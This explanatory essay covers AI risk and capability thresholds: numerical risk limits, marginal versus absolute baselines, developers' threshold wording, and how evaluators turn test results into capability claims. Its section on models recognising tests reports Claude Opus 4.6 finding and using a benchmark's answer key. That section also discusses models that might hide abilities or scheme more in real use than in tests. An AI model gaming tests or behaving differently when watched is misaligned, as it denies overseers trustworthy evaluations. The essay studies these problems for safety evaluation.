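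Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to want such limits for AI. Setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to see a risk estimate and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Measuring risk in expected deaths or financial losses also makes different dangers comparable. Without a common unit, a company might unknowingly tolerate a hundred times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Finally, a government that limits risk doesn't have to prescribe safeguards that may soon be out of date.

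Risks stated as numbers can also be added up. The US aerospace industry used to have a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three rocket launch hazards: explosive debris, toxic release and the pressure wave from a blast. It later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total. Four ratings of "low" can't be added this way, so readers of Anthropic's report can't tell whether the combined risk is still low.

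*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) calls for numerical thresholds so that people know when they are getting close to one. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that scenarios and numerical estimates belong together, because a scenario alone doesn't establish how probable the harm is. The US government has for years required insurers to put prices on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

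### Are the estimates good enough?

The main objection to limits of this kind is that risk estimates for AI are too uncertain to support them. Koessler and colleagues concede most of this objection. There is little data from past incidents, researchers have a poor understanding of why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies and governments.

Aircraft engineers can't directly observe a one-in-a-billion failure rate, so they work it out from the failure rates of parts, which they can test. An analyst can break an attack into steps in the same way, but unlike aircraft parts, human attackers look for another method when the first is blocked, and a misaligned model might too.

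Raman and colleagues think estimates for rare catastrophes may span a very broad range. If the limit is one in 100,000 a year and the estimate runs from one in ten million to one in a thousand, we can't tell whether the risk exceeds the limit. A company that wants to release its model also has a reason to favour the bottom of the range, and the uncertainty makes this hard to detect. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts to estimate separate steps of an attack, so that no one expert can easily steer the total, or having regulators make their own estimates.

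Choosing the limit is difficult even with good estimates, because limits in other industries vary too widely to give AI developers a single number to adopt. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues report that one British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a probability of one in a million a year. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels allows only one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter.

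They would also have to choose a period over which to measure risk. Aviation risk is measured per flight-hour and nuclear power risk per reactor-year. A year might suit AI companies' planning, but a biological weapon can take several years to develop, so the harm from this year's model might come after the year ends.

Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them, mainly by helping companies decide where to set their capability thresholds. That seems right for now. The uncertainty in risk estimates is a good reason not to use them to approve or block releases automatically. It is a much weaker reason not to publish them, because a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it states that level.

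### Marginal and absolute risk

An estimate of risk also needs a starting point. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) defines absolute risk as the total amount and marginal risk as the difference from some baseline. The baseline might be a world without AI, the models available in 2023, the company's own previous model or a competitor's model.

For harms that already occur without AI, the marginal risk from AI is usually the useful figure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, from historical frequencies and case studies, and then estimates how much the models add. This method works less well for loss of control, which has no such baseline. Koessler and colleagues add that analysts should state the increase in absolute terms, since 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is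 far worse than 5 percent more deaths from sharks.

A small marginal risk can be misleading if the baseline rises with each release. Suppose that without AI, the chance of some catastrophe is 0.10 percent a year. Developers agree that a new model is safe enough if it adds no more than 0.02 percentage points to the risk from the models already available. Each new model is slightly more capable than the last and adds exactly 0.02 points, so the first brings the total to 0.12 percent and the tenth to 0.30 percent. If five developers each release two models a year, the total after five years is 1.10 percent, eleven times the original risk, even though every model met the agreed limit.

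If the developers had instead compared every model with a fixed baseline of a world without AI, and had allowed a total increase of 0.10 points, the fifth model would have reached the limit and the sixth would have failed.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) criticises developers for this kind of drift. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern AI systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline applied. With a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. They ask developers to say which baseline they use, to be more open about what drives the risk, and to be ready to reduce the cumulative risk by the time it gets too high.

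Senate Bill 53 comes close to a pre-AI baseline in one respect. It excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes frontier models. For example, a developer can cite a textbook to claim this exclusion, but not a rival's chatbot.

Companies' own policies have been more permissive. Williams and colleagues found in October 2025 that the policies of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if another developer has released a model with high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also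 promises to acknowledge the change publicly and to stay more protective than the other developer.

### When does comparison make sense?

The case for using marginal risk is that it measures how much a decision changes the risk. If terrorists can already get the same help from another model, withholding a new one protects nobody. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) defends comparison for cases where an organisation wants to replace an existing process with AI but can't measure the error rate of either. The organisation may still be able to tell whether the AI is worse than the existing process.

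European transport regulators use a comparable rule, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art. But that rule doesn't allow a small increase in risk with each new system, so it can't produce the rise in risk in the thought experiment. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

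The forum post *marginal risk is bs* goes further and dismisses the idea of marginal risk as an excuse to keep building dangerous systems. Its example is a biology laboratory so careless that it has a 1 percent chance each month of causing a pandemic. But a correct marginal calculation doesn't excuse the laboratory. If ten others are equally careless, and their accidents are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in a month is about 9.6 percent. Adding this laboratory raises the chance to about 10.5 percent, an increase of almost a full percentage point.

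The excuse that similar models already exist works only when one danger replaces another. A terrorist who has one capable model gains little from a second just like it. But accidents don't replace each other, and neither would two misaligned models at different companies. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that if a model sometimes gives harmful health advice, the harm probably grows with the number of people who use it, regardless of what other models do. Even a terrorist might gain from a second model if it had different strengths, since the two could be combined.

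A company that relies on the excuse also has to know that its rival's model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can usually tell. Companies often struggle to assess their own models, and rivals keep some safeguards secret. If several companies have the same policy, one developer cutting its safeguards could lead all of them to do the same.

In its February report, Anthropic promises to address both marginal and "absolute" risk for each threat. Marginal risk is the risk Anthropic's systems add to a post-AI baseline, which already includes the risk from other developers' systems. "Absolute" risk is the risk across the whole industry if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. Including it keeps Anthropic from excusing itself by pointing to careless competitors, although the summary table has only one rating for each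 threat. But that industry is hypothetical. If a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker protections, the actual total risk could be higher than Anthropic's "absolute" assessment suggests, while Anthropic's marginal contribution to misuse gets smaller.

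## How capability thresholds are defined

Developers rarely publish a limit on risk itself, so in practice they use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as coaching a beginner through making a known pathogen. Whether a model exceeds a risk limit, such as ten additional expected deaths a year, also depends on how many people want to attack and how well society defends itself.

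### Other kinds of threshold

Laws and company policies also contain thresholds that measure other things, and a single policy often mixes several kinds.

| Kind | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing operations used in training | 10^25 operations, as in the EU's AI Act |
| Capability | What the model can do | Helping a novice create a known biological threat |
| Usage | How far people rely on the model and what it can access | Heavy reliance on a model with access to sensitive systems |
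| Outcome | What has happened in the world | AI progress running at twice its earlier pace |
| Risk | The probability and severity of harm | At most a one-in-a-million chance a year of 1,000 deaths |
| Alert | An early sign, often a test score | A virology score that prompts a closer look |

Koessler and colleagues propose different uses for compute, capability and risk thresholds. Developers can easily measure training compute and forecast it early, but it indicates risk only through its rough link with capability. They would therefore use it to identify models that deserve scrutiny. They would use capability thresholds to trigger safeguards, because capability is a better guide to risk. Risk thresholds would be ideal if anyone could estimate risk reliably. These labels can mislead. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

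The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists its thresholds under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The threshold for misaligned AI depends partly on usage. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. A company could therefore cross this threshold by giving an existing model more access, and no test of the model before release would reveal it.

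OpenAI's definition of Critical AI self-improvement has a capability threshold and an outcome threshold, and a model qualifies by meeting either one. A model meets the capability threshold, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator, if it is a superhuman research scientist. It meets the outcome threshold, a lagging indicator, if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. The outcome threshold doesn't depend on artificial tests, but by the time anyone can confirm that a model has met it, the company has been working with the model for months.

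The main thresholds in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) are "critical capability levels". The framework also uses alert thresholds, which warn that a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. When a model sets off an alert, Google DeepMind studies how close it is to that level. If the model is still far from that level and the risks are acceptable, the company may move the alert threshold. A headline that a model has "crossed a threshold" could therefore mean that the model is dangerous without safeguards, or only that it needs closer study.

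### Actor, task, degree of help and baseline

A well-formed threshold for misuse specifies who gets the help, what they are trying to do, how much the model helps them, and the baseline for measuring that help. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons has all four parts. The actor is a "novice" with a basic relevant technical background, and the task is to create a known threat. The model's help must be "meaningful" and enable the novice to create the threat. The baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

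Many thresholds are incomplete. The table below uses the September 2025 wording of Google DeepMind's cyber threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares that wording with competitors' thresholds. Meta's entry combines one of the company's threat scenarios with its general test for whether a danger is new.

| Threshold | Actor | Task | Degree of help | Baseline |
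|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novice with basic technical background | Create a known threat | "Meaningful", and enough to enable it | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or no human at all | Develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete production of a regulated or new one | Enables the expert, or does all the work | None stated |
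| OpenAI High, cyber | None stated | Attack reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit useful flaws | Automation that removes bottlenecks | None stated |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | No human, or someone who only sets the goal | Exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack | Does all the work | None stated |
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with, say, a science degree | Make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon, and use it | "Significantly help" | None stated |
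| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new weapon | Replaces a world-leading specialist | Best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | None stated | High-impact cyberattacks | "Sufficient uplift" for additional severe harm | No generative AI |
| Meta, known weapons | Small cells with low or moderate skill | Complex laboratory procedures | "Substantially contribute" | Tools without general-purpose AI |

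Capability thresholds are usually vaguest about how much help a model must provide. If a trial finds that 5 percent of novices complete a task without the model and 9 percent complete it with the model, evaluators can't tell from the words "meaningful", "significantly" or "substantially" whether that difference meets the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is more concrete, because an evaluator can at least ask what a particular specialist contributes to a project and whether the model could contribute the same.

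The choice of baseline matters more as models improve. A chatbot no better than the best models of 2023 could still be more useful than the tools of 2021, so it might give meaningful help by OpenAI's baseline and none by Anthropic's. A fixed year also keeps the baseline from rising with each release. But evaluators have to recreate the conditions of an increasingly distant year, and volunteers in a control group would have to work without tools they now use every day.

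OpenAI's two levels differ in the kind of danger as well as its size. Abilities at the High level significantly increase an existing danger, such as attacks with known pathogens. Abilities at the Critical level create a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. This is why threats at the Critical level can lack a human actor, since the model may do the whole job itself.

Thresholds for automated AI research fit the four-part scheme less well, because the "actor" is the developer's own staff. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement if its effect equals giving each of the company's researchers a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

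Google DeepMind's cyber threshold also differs from the others because it depends on additional expected harm, so Anterola and colleagues classify it as outcome-oriented. OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. An evaluator can apply OpenAI's wording after watching the model attack a test network, but applying Google DeepMind's also requires estimating how much harm the ability would cause, which capability thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary.

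### From a tolerable risk to a capability level

Koessler and colleagues describe how a developer could derive a capability threshold instead of choosing one by judgement. The developer first sets a risk threshold, the most risk it will tolerate. It then builds a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, it finds the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold, and the safeguards that would bring the risk back under it.

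If c stands for a level of capability, the estimated risk at that level is

R(c) = sum over pathways of P(pathway | c) × harm from that pathway

where P(pathway | c) is the probability that the pathway leads to harm in a given year, if a model with capability c is available. The capability threshold is the lowest c at which R(c) is greater than the tolerable risk.

In a hypothetical case with two pathways, an attack by a beginner would kill 1,000 people and an attack by a trained team would kill a million. The table lists the probabilities that the AI model adds with no safeguards in place.

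| What the model can do | Beginner's attack, per year | Trained team's attack, per year | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer textbook questions | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| Diagnose failed experiments | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250,000 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| Guide a whole project | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50,000 | 10 + 20 = 30 |

If society tolerates ten additional deaths a year, the threshold is the point at which a model can guide a whole project. A sensible developer would set its alert threshold one step earlier, when the model can diagnose failed experiments.

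The threshold is sensitive to the analyst's estimate of how likely an attack is. If the trained team's attack is three times as likely as the analyst thought, a model that diagnoses failed experiments adds 14 expected deaths, and the threshold drops one level even though the test results are the same.

The appropriate threshold also depends on how a developer releases its model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a factor for exposure. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers and lower for one with restricted access. It can be higher if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then copy the model, remove its safety training and build it into other tools. With a factor of 2, the second row of the table gives 12 expected deaths instead of 6, so a developer that publishes its weights would need the lower threshold.

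Ability also varies along more than one dimension. One model might be excellent at planning experiments and poor at diagnosing failures, while another is the reverse. The threshold then has to be a set of combinations of abilities that are each dangerous enough, and a short sentence in a policy can only approximate that set.

### When the stages of an attack depend on each other

An attack has stages, so the probability of a pathway is usually calculated by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage. Suppose a group has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and release it, and about 10 percent of groups could manage each stage. Multiplying the three figures implies that about one group in a thousand could manage all three. This is correct only if groups that succeed at one stage are no more or less likely than other groups to succeed at the next.

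It is more plausible that some groups are good at every stage. If one group in ten is skilled and has a 90 percent chance at each of the three stages, while the rest have a 1 percent chance, the average success rate at each stage is still about 10 percent. But about 7 percent of groups complete the attack, over 70 times as many as if every group had a 10 percent chance at each stage. A group that passes the first stage is probably skilled, so its chance of passing the second is about 82 percent.

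Dependence between stages also changes how much an AI model adds. Suppose a model gives every group a 90 percent chance of growing the pathogen but doesn't help with the other two stages. If the stages are independent, the share of groups that succeed rises from about 0.1 percent to 0.9 percent. If skill is concentrated, the share rises by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, because the skilled groups could already grow the pathogen and the others still fail to obtain or release it. A model that gives every group a 90 percent chance at all three stages raises the share to 73 percent in both cases.

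In this example, an analyst who assumes independence underestimates how many attacks would succeed without AI and overestimates the danger of help with a single stage by a factor of about a hundred. This supports defining thresholds by help with a whole project. The conclusion would reverse if the groups were all skilled in most respects but stuck at the same stage, because help with that stage would then make success much more likely.

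Anterola and colleagues use the right formula, in which each stage's probability assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. But they acknowledge that their estimates don't vary with the attacker's skill or account for correlation between stages. They also allow for alternative ways to complete a stage. If a hacker has a 30 percent chance of getting in by tricking an employee and an independent 20 percent chance of getting in through a software flaw, the chance that at least one works is 44 percent.

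### Has any developer done this?

No developer is known to have set its thresholds by this method. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies were starting to model risks but had no clear limits to compare the results with. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues still called the companies' thresholds ad hoc and thinly justified.

OpenAI follows part of the derivation. A group of its leaders reviews and approves a threat model for each category of danger, but OpenAI gives no figure for the "meaningful" increase in risk that its thresholds are supposed to mark. Google DeepMind starts with pathways to harm and identifies the minimum abilities each one requires, which resembles the later steps of the derivation without the first. Under this method, two pathways that need the same abilities would produce the same threshold even if one were a thousand times more likely to end in disaster.

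Companies may have done calculations they haven't published. But a derived threshold would include a limit and a list of probabilities that outsiders could dispute, and the published thresholds include neither.

### Models that fit the wording badly

Any threshold that stands in for risk will sometimes be wrong. For example, a model may meet a threshold's wording yet seem harmless. Anthropic's original 2023 policy required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly the ability to survive and copy itself without human help. By October 2024, Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the levels it had first considered, didn't warrant those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing. In April 2025, OpenAI similarly put autonomous replication among the abilities it studies without setting thresholds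 for them.

The opposite error, where a model adds significant risk without meeting the threshold, is more worrying. Suppose a model could not replace a world-leading weapons specialist but let one finish a year's work in a month. A team using it would still have to recruit the specialist, so the model would not meet Anthropic's current wording for novel weapons, even though it would make an attack more likely. In a similar real case, the August risk report says that Anthropic's models may provide significant uplift and yet fall short of the new wording, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found a comparable gap in February's report, where Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI research could accelerate greatly without being fully automated.

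A safety margin helps with models that fall just short of a threshold. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model under its ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, the stricter safeguards applied, even without proof that the model had crossed one. A margin doesn't help when a model is dangerous in a way the threshold doesn't describe, as with the fast assistant in the invented example, which might be far from able to replace a specialist.

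The effect of such a miss depends on what else the policy requires. Google DeepMind treats a model that reaches none of its critical capability levels as acceptable for release, reasoning that it shouldn't be able to contribute substantially to severe harm. That inference is only as reliable as the list of pathways to harm used to set the levels. In April 2026, the company added lower "tracked capability levels" for significant but less severe risks, so fewer models now pass without further assessment. Anthropic's policy requires an assessment of the remaining risk for each threat whether or not a model has crossed the threshold, so the company could notice a danger that the threshold's wording doesn't cover.

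Mowshowitz takes capability thresholds "seriously" but no longer literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but looks harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or find some other way to ignore it. If a model stays under the threshold but obviously poses the kind of risk it was meant to catch, he expects the developer to act as if the model had crossed it. Acting on such risks makes up for gaps in the wording, but changing or ignoring thresholds makes it hard for outsiders to know what the developer has committed to.

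### Anthropic's new wording for two thresholds

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged its models against new definitions for novel weapons and automated AI research. It had adopted these definitions between April and July.

In February 2026, the novel weapons threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It applied only to weapons capable of far more damage than COVID-19. Since 26 May, the threshold has covered models that can replace scarce human experts. A well-resourced team must be able to use the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when the team would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top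 programmes.

Mowshowitz considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at it. The new wording is narrower about the kind of help that counts but broader on severity, because an event comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. A model that could replace a specialist in making a weapon capable of that much harm would meet the new threshold but might not have met the old one.

The February threshold for automated research applied to a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Some readers took this to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities, which may require much more than twice the research output. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress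 would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain.

By July, the definition gave two ways for a model to cross the threshold. The first is that the model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that Anthropic observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would have expected or the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, whichever is faster.

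The threshold excludes one case that an uplift test would include. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools but holds steady with them, it is twice as fast as it would have been, yet the threshold is not met. Anthropic reasons that a steady rate may well stay steady, and it intends the threshold as a warning of progress that feeds on itself. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

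Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever a model crosses a threshold, but rewording the automated research threshold would still change when two duties begin, because that threshold also defines a "highly capable" model. If a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions, Anthropic must get an outside review. If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors with such a model, it promises to delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

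### Should a developer revise its own thresholds?

The first thresholds were guesses about models that did not yet exist, so some were likely to need correction. For example, two competing companies came to treat autonomous replication less as a trigger and more as a subject for research. Mowshowitz also points out that if rules can never be relaxed, companies are discouraged from adopting strict ones. They would set every threshold high enough to be sure of never regretting it.

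Keeping an outdated threshold can also make a developer less safe, because it may spend months on safeguards against a minor danger while a more serious one has none. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. If the sharper definitions are accurate, the company can focus on the threats where its work helps most.

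The argument against revising thresholds is that an if-then commitment is useful because the company makes it before knowing which model the rule will delay. Once a finished model is waiting for release, the company has a strong commercial motive to find any reason for changing the rule convincing. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case "should not count", and to accept some real disadvantages from doing so. He would allow changes on good evidence but would set the bar much higher than it is now, especially when a release is pending.

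Both arguments are sound, but I find neither decisive by itself. The most important factor is whether a revision comes before or after the developer knows which models it affects. Anthropic's rewording took effect on July 8, and the August report covers the company's models as of July 15. A week is too short for outsiders to be confident that the models didn't influence the wording. But the dates don't show that they did, and METR later found it plausible that models from that July had crossed the threshold anyway, so the revision does not appear to have set the threshold beyond their capabilities.

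Anthropic publishes a log of changes to its policy, and its board must approve them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with a role in the company's governance. But the company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Two additional rules would preserve most of the purpose of a commitment. A developer could delay any relaxation until the next generation of models, and it could report how its current models fare under both the old and new wording, so that readers could see whether the change affected the result.

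### Thresholds shared across companies

When each developer defines its own thresholds, two companies can make similar promises and act on them at very different points. A company with a strict threshold may come under pressure to match a competitor with a loose one. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum and a shared way of measuring it. Any company could set a stricter threshold, and auditors could compare companies even before a regulator had the power to enforce the minimum.

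For cyberattacks, they judge that OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum at that level is feasible. Anthropic has no cyber threshold to compare because it dropped the category in February 2026 without ever deciding where the threshold was. Neither of the other two companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's Critical level. For biological weapons, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support a number.

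The cyber proposal converts each threshold into additional expected harm per year, allowing for how the developer releases the model. The researchers acknowledge that the inputs are weak, since the probabilities, attack volumes and exposure factors are illustrative assumptions. They estimate that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion of harm a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. California's law sets its bar for a catastrophic incident at $1 billion, or 0.2 percent of that estimate. Nobody could detect an increase that small in the annual total, so an auditor would have to rely on the proposal's model of individual pathways, whose results depend mostly on these assumptions.

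The proposal looks more promising for automated AI research, where it replaces expected harm with the observed rate of progress. An assessor would measure AI progress, establish the earlier trend, and check whether a model breaks it. Anterola and colleagues say this minimum already covers the language of all three companies. It would share the drawback of outcome thresholds, because an assessor can detect a break in a trend only after it has begun.

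Shared definitions also don't settle who should decide how much risk is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice. Anthropic favours outside bodies that would decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. It also favours countries aligning their standards of evidence.

The common thresholds closest to legislation use simpler measures, such as training compute and company revenue. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) recommended that new duties apply to developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who have either more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research and development spending. Anthropic added that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make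 sense.

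## From test results to a claim about capability

Evaluators have to turn the capability threshold written in a policy into a test. OpenAI's High threshold, for example, covers a model that could help a novice create a known biological threat. Evaluators can't test this by giving novices a dangerous pathogen, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe or simplified tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. In a typical proxy task, the model reads about a failed virology experiment and picks the likely cause from a list.

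A proxy score supports a claim about capability only if the task requires much the same skills as the real activity and the score reflects what the model can do. Researchers call the match between a test and what it is supposed to measure "construct validity". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates studies on this partly by whether the researchers checked other explanations for their results, such as memorisation. A model that saw a virology question and its answer in training can get the question right without being good at troubleshooting experiments.

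### Tasks easier or harder than the real one

In ProtocolQA, a common biology test, the model has to correct errors that were inserted into published laboratory instructions. A real attacker could just look up the correct instructions, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, its mid-2025 analysis of eight companies' tests. Epoch AI puts more weight on the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, whose questions often depend on practical knowledge that virologists rarely write down. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 percent on the test's questions in their own specialities.

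Small changes to a test can greatly alter its difficulty, and an easier version can hide one model's improvement over another. OpenAI gave its o3 model an early version of the virology test in which each question had one correct option, and o3 scored 59 percent, the same as the older o1. When SecureBio required the models to select every correct option, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025).

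Both formats are written tests, and they leave out manual skill and access to a laboratory. Epoch AI thinks sceptics may overstate the importance of manual skill, but agrees that written tests can't settle the question. Laboratory trials can also mislead, in either direction. Volunteers who are given a fully equipped laboratory don't have to set one up, a step that might stop a terrorist. Volunteers with only a few weeks and no strong motive may also give up where a terrorist would keep trying.

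*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) recommends defining the ability in advance and looking for agreement between different kinds of test. The tests have to differ in ways relevant to that ability, because five written tests could agree perfectly without showing whether a novice can keep a cell culture alive.

### Getting the model's best performance

Evaluators also need to get the model to do its best, which they call elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from cybersecurity. In an initial test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of memory flaws in software. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that supplies its tools and organises its work. It then exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent when it had several attempts.

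Even without a better scaffold, a model is more likely to succeed if it is allowed more attempts. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has an 89 percent chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, noted in June 2025 that Google DeepMind had raised its score on a test of AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Which figure is more relevant depends on the task. A hacker can usually see at once whether an attack worked, so ten attempts take little effort, whereas each failure in a laboratory may use up weeks and scarce materials.

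Refusals can also lower a score, so developers often test "helpful-only" versions of a model, which have not been trained to refuse. Even these versions can understate a model's ability. Anthropic found that the finished versions of its Claude 4 models did better on one long virology task than the helpful-only versions it had tested.

A score can also overstate a model's capability. If a model can browse the internet, it may look up the answer to a question meant to test its reasoning. OpenAI therefore reported o3's results on hacking challenges only for runs without browsing. It allowed the model 12 attempts at each challenge and still called the results a likely lower bound.

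Outside evaluators often have too little time and access to draw out a model's abilities well. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access that evaluators could state alongside their results. These range from only sending prompts and reading the answers to examining the model's internals and getting comprehensive information about the model. If evaluators with the lowest level of access fail to find a dangerous ability, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks it than the same result with more access.

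### When the model recognises the test

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research. The model found the answer key online and used it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) points out that the score reflected skill at exploiting the test as well as skill at research. A model that recognizes a test could also score lower, if it had a reason to hide what it can do.

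Models can recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined models' internal states, it found signs of recognition on about 26 percent of the problems in a coding test and 16 percent of those in a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. In a separate evaluation, roughly 9 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts mentioned that it might be in a test. These figures come from different tests, so the gap between them only suggests that some recognition goes unmentioned. Signs of recognition also don't show that a model behaved differently.

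Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose measuring the change in behaviour directly. An auditor gives the model the same tasks in a setting that looks like a test and in one that looks like ordinary use, and subtracts one rate from the other:

ED = P(test) − P(use)

The evaluation differential (ED) is the rate of a behavior in tests minus its rate in real use. In one example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and the developer's limit for real use is 10 percent. If other evidence puts ED at −20 percentage points, the model schemes 25 percent of the time in real use, so it exceeds the limit even though it seemed to pass.

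Running more tests of the same kind would not reveal a difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use. Averaging results from both settings would not reveal it either, because a model that always shows some behaviour in tests and never in use has the same average as one that shows it half the time in both.

This problem doesn't undermine a claim that a model did something in a test, but it makes a claim that a model rarely does something much less reliable, particularly if the model could suppress the behaviour. The method is hard to apply to some dangerous capabilities because it needs a realistic version of the same task outside a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues would label a claim undetermined if its scenario exists only as a test.

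### Ruling a capability out and showing that it is present

A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have found the right tools, prompts or training. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds.

Developers nevertheless make rule-out claims, in which they conclude from the evidence that a model is below a capability threshold. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out evaluations from rule-in evaluations. A rule-out evaluation uses tasks that a model above the threshold should manage, so failing them suggests that the model is below it. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It is harder to run and usually requires a trial with human participants. Such trials were rare in mid-2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human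 uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers and listed only one trial, for Anthropic.

Evaluators learn much less when a model passes a rule-out test than when it fails. Suppose, for example, that they initially think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the test 99 percent of the time, and a model without it would pass 60 percent of the time.

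| Result | Probability that the model has the ability |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 10 percent |
| The model fails | 0.3 percent |
| The model passes | 15 percent |

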